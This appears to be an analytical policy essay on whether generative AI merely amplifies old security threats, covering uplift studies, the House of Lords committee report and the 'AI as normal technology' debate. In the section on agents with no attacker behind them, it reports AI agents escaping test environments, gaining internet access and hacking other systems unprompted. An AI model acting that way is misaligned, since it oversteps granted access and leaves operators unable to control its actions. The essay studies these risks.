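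The models help a great deal with written work. In a small trial of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored an average of 25 per cent, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent. Another 2025 study, *Virology Capabilities Test*, put questions about practical laboratory problems to experts and models. Expert virologists answered 22 per cent correctly, even though the questions matched their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 answered 44 per cent. This weakens the idea that models can provide only textbook knowledge, although answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

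The strongest test of hands-on skill is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use language models. Only 5.2 per cent of the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without.

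This supports the 2023 view, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. But the percentages represent only about four and five people, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the results were pooled, the best estimate was that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Models have also improved a great deal since then. If a later trial found a large effect, the threat would come from a new kind of attacker, people without training who could do what had previously required it.

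### Agents with no attacker behind them

The amplifier description fits least well the cases in which an AI agent broke out of its limits without anyone directing it to attack. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which described the pause, OpenAI said it now trained its frontier models without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

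OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), discusses one incident, involving OpenAI and the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face, as an early example of "significant capabilities and loss of control multiplying risk". CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous while obeying a malicious user, or disobey without being dangerous, but that the two problems combine when a model carries out much of an attack in pursuit of a goal its operators did not intend.

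The claim that generative AI mainly amplifies existing threats fits well when a model follows an attacker's instructions. It fits much less well when an agent attacks without being told to, because the source of the harm is new even if the techniques and targets are ordinary. In 2023, CETaS treated misbehaving agents mainly as a reliability problem.

Software was escaping its author's control long before generative AI. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. But Morris wrote his program to break into other machines and chose its methods, whereas the operators of these agents had not asked for a break-in.

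The difference matters for the law, because the usual reassurance about an amplified threat is that existing law already covers it. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, makes unauthorised access an offence only if the person responsible intended it and knew it was unauthorised. It is unclear who would meet that test when an agent breaks in on its own initiative. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that develop the models, but some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

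## How is the claim used in arguments about novel AI risk?

Janjeva and colleagues claimed in 2023 that generative AI mainly amplifies existing security threats. Other people use the same idea to argue that warnings of unprecedented danger from AI are overblown, but the CETaS report seems to have had little to do with this. Its first press coverage was about something else, and few later publications appear to cite it for this claim.

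Tech Monitor, a technology news site, opened its December 2023 article with the warning that unintended consequences of generative AI could seriously harm national security. It gave one sentence to the claim that generative AI amplifies existing threats. UKAuthority, which covers technology in the public sector, led with the same warning a month later and left out the distinction between old and new threats. Both articles used the same statement from Ardi Janjeva, who said policymakers "must change the way they think and operate" to prepare for unintended harms. Their wording is so similar that both probably drew on a press release, in which case CETaS was promoting its report as a warning about a neglected risk.

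### The House of Lords report

The main policy example of the idea is *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), which the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published seven weeks after the CETaS report. The committee heard from 41 expert witnesses and looked three years ahead. In paragraph 114, it concluded that language models would at first strengthen people who already meant harm, "rather than introducing qualitatively new risks".

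The footnote to that sentence cites three witnesses from technology companies, five written submissions, and the UK Government's assessment of October 2023 (Annex B), but not the CETaS report. One of the submissions came from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, who wrote it before the Bletchley Park summit and so before CETaS published its report. They drew on an earlier CETaS paper that Janjeva had led, so some of the centre's thinking may have reached the committee that way. Because of this overlap, the Lords report is weak as independent confirmation of the claim.

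The committee judged three levels of risk separately:

| Risk | How likely | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term misuse, with minor to moderate impacts | The most immediate concern over three years | Existing defences scaled up quickly |
| Catastrophe: more than 1,000 UK deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage | Not likely within three years, but possible | Warning indicators, and mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models |
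| Existential risk: a global threat to human life | Almost certainly not within three years, and very probably not within ten | Monitoring, without distraction from nearer risks |

"Moderate" sounds milder than it is, because the committee took its scale from the government's National Risk Register, where a moderate event kills 41 to 200 people or costs hundreds of millions of pounds. Two of the committee's reasonable worst cases were amplified versions of old threats. One was so much AI-generated abuse imagery that the police could not cope, and the other was foreign or domestic interference that left a lasting dispute over a national election.

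The committee saw "no cause for panic" about catastrophic risk, but it called the lack of agreed warning signs an "intelligence blind spot". It was more dismissive of existential risk, which it thought people exaggerated, although its witnesses disagreed with each other. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that current systems could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he was not certain that fixing this would take more than 20 years.

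The committee also thought the government had moved "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". In 2023, ministers turned a taskforce for building up British AI into a safety institute and disbanded the AI Council, which had advised on wider adoption. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, likewise finds that the UK changed its approach in response to talk of a threat to humanity. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told the committee that the work was still balanced and only the rhetoric had changed.

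But the committee's case for rebalancing was mostly economic. It feared that the UK would fall behind its competitors and come to depend on a few foreign companies, which would be just as worrying if every AI threat were new. The amplifier claim supports only the smaller part of the recommendation, which was to focus more deliberately on near-term risks.

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, made the economic case when the Lords debated the report that November. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), she said the country could not "let fear dominate the conversation" and that the greatest danger was missing the opportunities. In the same speech, she asked for better early warning of catastrophic risks, particularly as AI agents became more autonomous.

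### From "mostly old" to "overblown"

Pieced together from statements like these, the argument for reassurance runs:

1. Most present threats from generative AI are old ones, amplified.
2. Strengthening existing defences can deal with old threats.
3. So talk of unprecedented danger is overblown.
4. So policy should put near-term misuse first.

The first premise was a fair judgement in 2023, but readers can easily take "most" to mean "all", or treat a count of threats as a measure of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine out of ten threats are old and each costs £1 billion a year, while the tenth is new and has a 1 per cent chance each year of costing £2 trillion. The old threats then cost £9 billion a year in total and the new one costs an average of £20 billion, so most of the expected harm comes from the new threat.

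A sceptic will ask where the 1 per cent came from. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise this kind of objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), probably the most developed case for treating AI as continuous with earlier technologies. Kapoor also led the 2024 work on marginal risk. They call catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user, a "speculative" risk, because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the matter. The comparison is good, but it doesn't support complacency, because the astronomers found out by continuing to measure. The equivalent for AI is the work on warning signs that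 the Lords committee wanted.

The first premise is also about the present, which for CETaS was 2023. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists four properties of generative AI that create security risks. Three of them (realistic output, low cost and fine control) make AI better at producing content, and lead to deception, bulk phishing and impersonation, the threats that the amplifier claim describes best. The fourth, autonomy combined with tool use, moves the danger "from harmful output to harmful action". CETaS discussed agents in 2023, but as a future development.

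The Lords committee listed catastrophic risks that included agents able to roam the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks, citing research suggesting that nobody had built one yet. Less than two years later, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed partly fit that description. The Alan Turing Institute had told the committee that "we cannot predict what even larger models could do". In the debate, Lord Knight of Weymouth accepted that catastrophe was not imminent but still wanted rules for it, because he thought systems more intelligent than people would be far more dangerous than any existing ones.

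People who expect continuity can answer that the pattern has held through three years of rapid progress, since the NCSC was still describing attacks in much the same terms in late 2026. That is some evidence about the next three years, but it is weaker because the systems themselves have changed in kind.

### Can existing defences cope?

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the second premise with the example of phishing. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, because only the attacker knows how the email will be used. Training models to refuse will therefore either block legitimate users or fail to stop criminals. The main defences have to be email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training, which defenders built against human attackers over decades and can strengthen against AI. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would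 concentrate on screening orders for materials. This argument works however capable the model is, at least as long as defenders keep up.

People who run such defences doubt that they are keeping up. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) reports interviews with trust and safety staff, who protect users of online services from abuse. They said attackers were using AI to scale up faster than existing defences could adapt, straining content review, legal teams and investigators. Those working in child safety said the lists used to recognise known abuse images would have to change, both technically and in how people use them. These are practitioners' impressions, not measured rates, but the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had also warned that attackers could move first while defenders took time to upgrade.

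Kapoor and Narayanan concede a good deal of this in a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They call governments' record on funding resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, "underwhelming". They still prefer resilience to restricting AI models, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would provide little extra time. On this view, existing kinds of defence can deal with amplified threats if they are funded, a condition that people who use the second premise for reassurance tend to leave out.

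The follow-up also has an example showing that a new threat isn't necessarily a more dangerous one. The internet created entirely new classes of attack, such as worms, which are programs that spread through networks by themselves. Attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders caught up through better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Fairly ordinary defences can therefore work against a new threat, even though they sometimes fail against old ones.

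### Is talk of unprecedented danger overblown?

Even if the first two premises were true without qualification, the third step would not follow, because a threat can be serious without being new, as pandemic influenza is. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry about amplification. They expect "normal" AI to bring risks such as mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and democratic backsliding, with AI as "an amplifier of existing instabilities in our society". A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation, and expects people to misread the word "normal".

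The idea that people overreact to new technology has historical support. Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, argued in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023) that fears about new technologies tend to grow and then fade as people get used to them, and that legislators should not act when fear is at its peak. This pattern is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show which of today's warnings are wrong, and legislators have also acted too slowly. The Lords committee gave an example of each mistake. An Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of motor vehicles with a red flag, and seatbelts, invented in 1885, did not become compulsory for British drivers until 1983.

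The third step also stretches a finding about misuse to cover every kind of AI risk. Evidence that criminals use AI for fraud is almost no help in judging whether an AI system might escape its operators' control. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this and address loss of control separately. They argue that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable at lesser ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of anything important. A system might also behave well only until it had gained enough power to misbehave. They treat this as an engineering problem, and expect advances in AI to help detect deception as well as enable it.

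The incidents of 2026 give this account mixed support. The agents' break-ins happened during testing, when failures are supposed to do little harm, but OpenAI's pause in training was close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Neither outcome is related to whether crimes such as phishing predate generative AI.

### Should near-term misuse come first?

Putting near-term misuse first makes sense for a police force, which has victims to deal with now, but it is too narrow a rule for a whole government. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a multi-round survey of European experts, found that a number of them worried more about the near to medium term than about existential risk. But the experts' top two emerging issues were the physical infrastructure of AI (chips, data centres, energy and water) and the concentration of power in a few companies. Both are near-term concerns, but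 neither is misuse in the sense of fraud or hacking.

Prioritising one risk can also rule out measures against another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour encouraging open-source AI because it spreads power and defensive tools more widely, but they admit it could make an uncontrollable system harder to contain. Keeping advanced models in a few hands would instead concentrate power and limit access to defensive tools. They don't think compromise will resolve this conflict, though they see some measures, such as greater transparency, as useful on either view. Anyone who puts misuse first therefore sometimes risks making other dangers worse, and the amplifier claim doesn't help in judging how likely that is.

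### The case for novelty

The leading warnings about new AI risks are consistent with the claim that AI amplifies existing threats. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* in October 2023, two months before the CETaS report. They expected AI to amplify existing harms and create new ones as companies built autonomous systems that could plan and pursue goals. They worried most that nobody knew how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intended. A survey of fraud and disinformation could not have confirmed or refuted that worry.

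The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, also describes a threat that is partly new, in which new attackers would use existing kinds of weapons. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the report's warning that AI can "lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm" with biological and chemical weapons.

Other critics say that people who emphasize continuity overlook how AI differs from earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay prompted Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up, agrees with them that AI is changing the labour market slowly. But he thinks its risks are abnormal because it develops capabilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that governments may therefore have to stop companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions tend to grow and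 fall on companies that have not themselves done the harm. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, disputes an earlier step in their reasoning. Its author accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but calls it a "non sequitur" to conclude from this that the technology is normal. The author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because a country has the most to lose from slowing down its own defences when it faces an abnormal technology.

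In *Future Shock* (2024), Leslie and Perini of the Alan Turing Institute describe "a new scale and order" of risks to societies and the living world. They are less concerned with rogue machines than with the rush to build and sell ever larger models, and the concentration of data, computing power and skills in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about much the same concentration of power but classify it as amplification. CETaS treated greater scale as a sign that an old threat had grown, whereas Leslie and Perini treat it as part of what makes the risks new.
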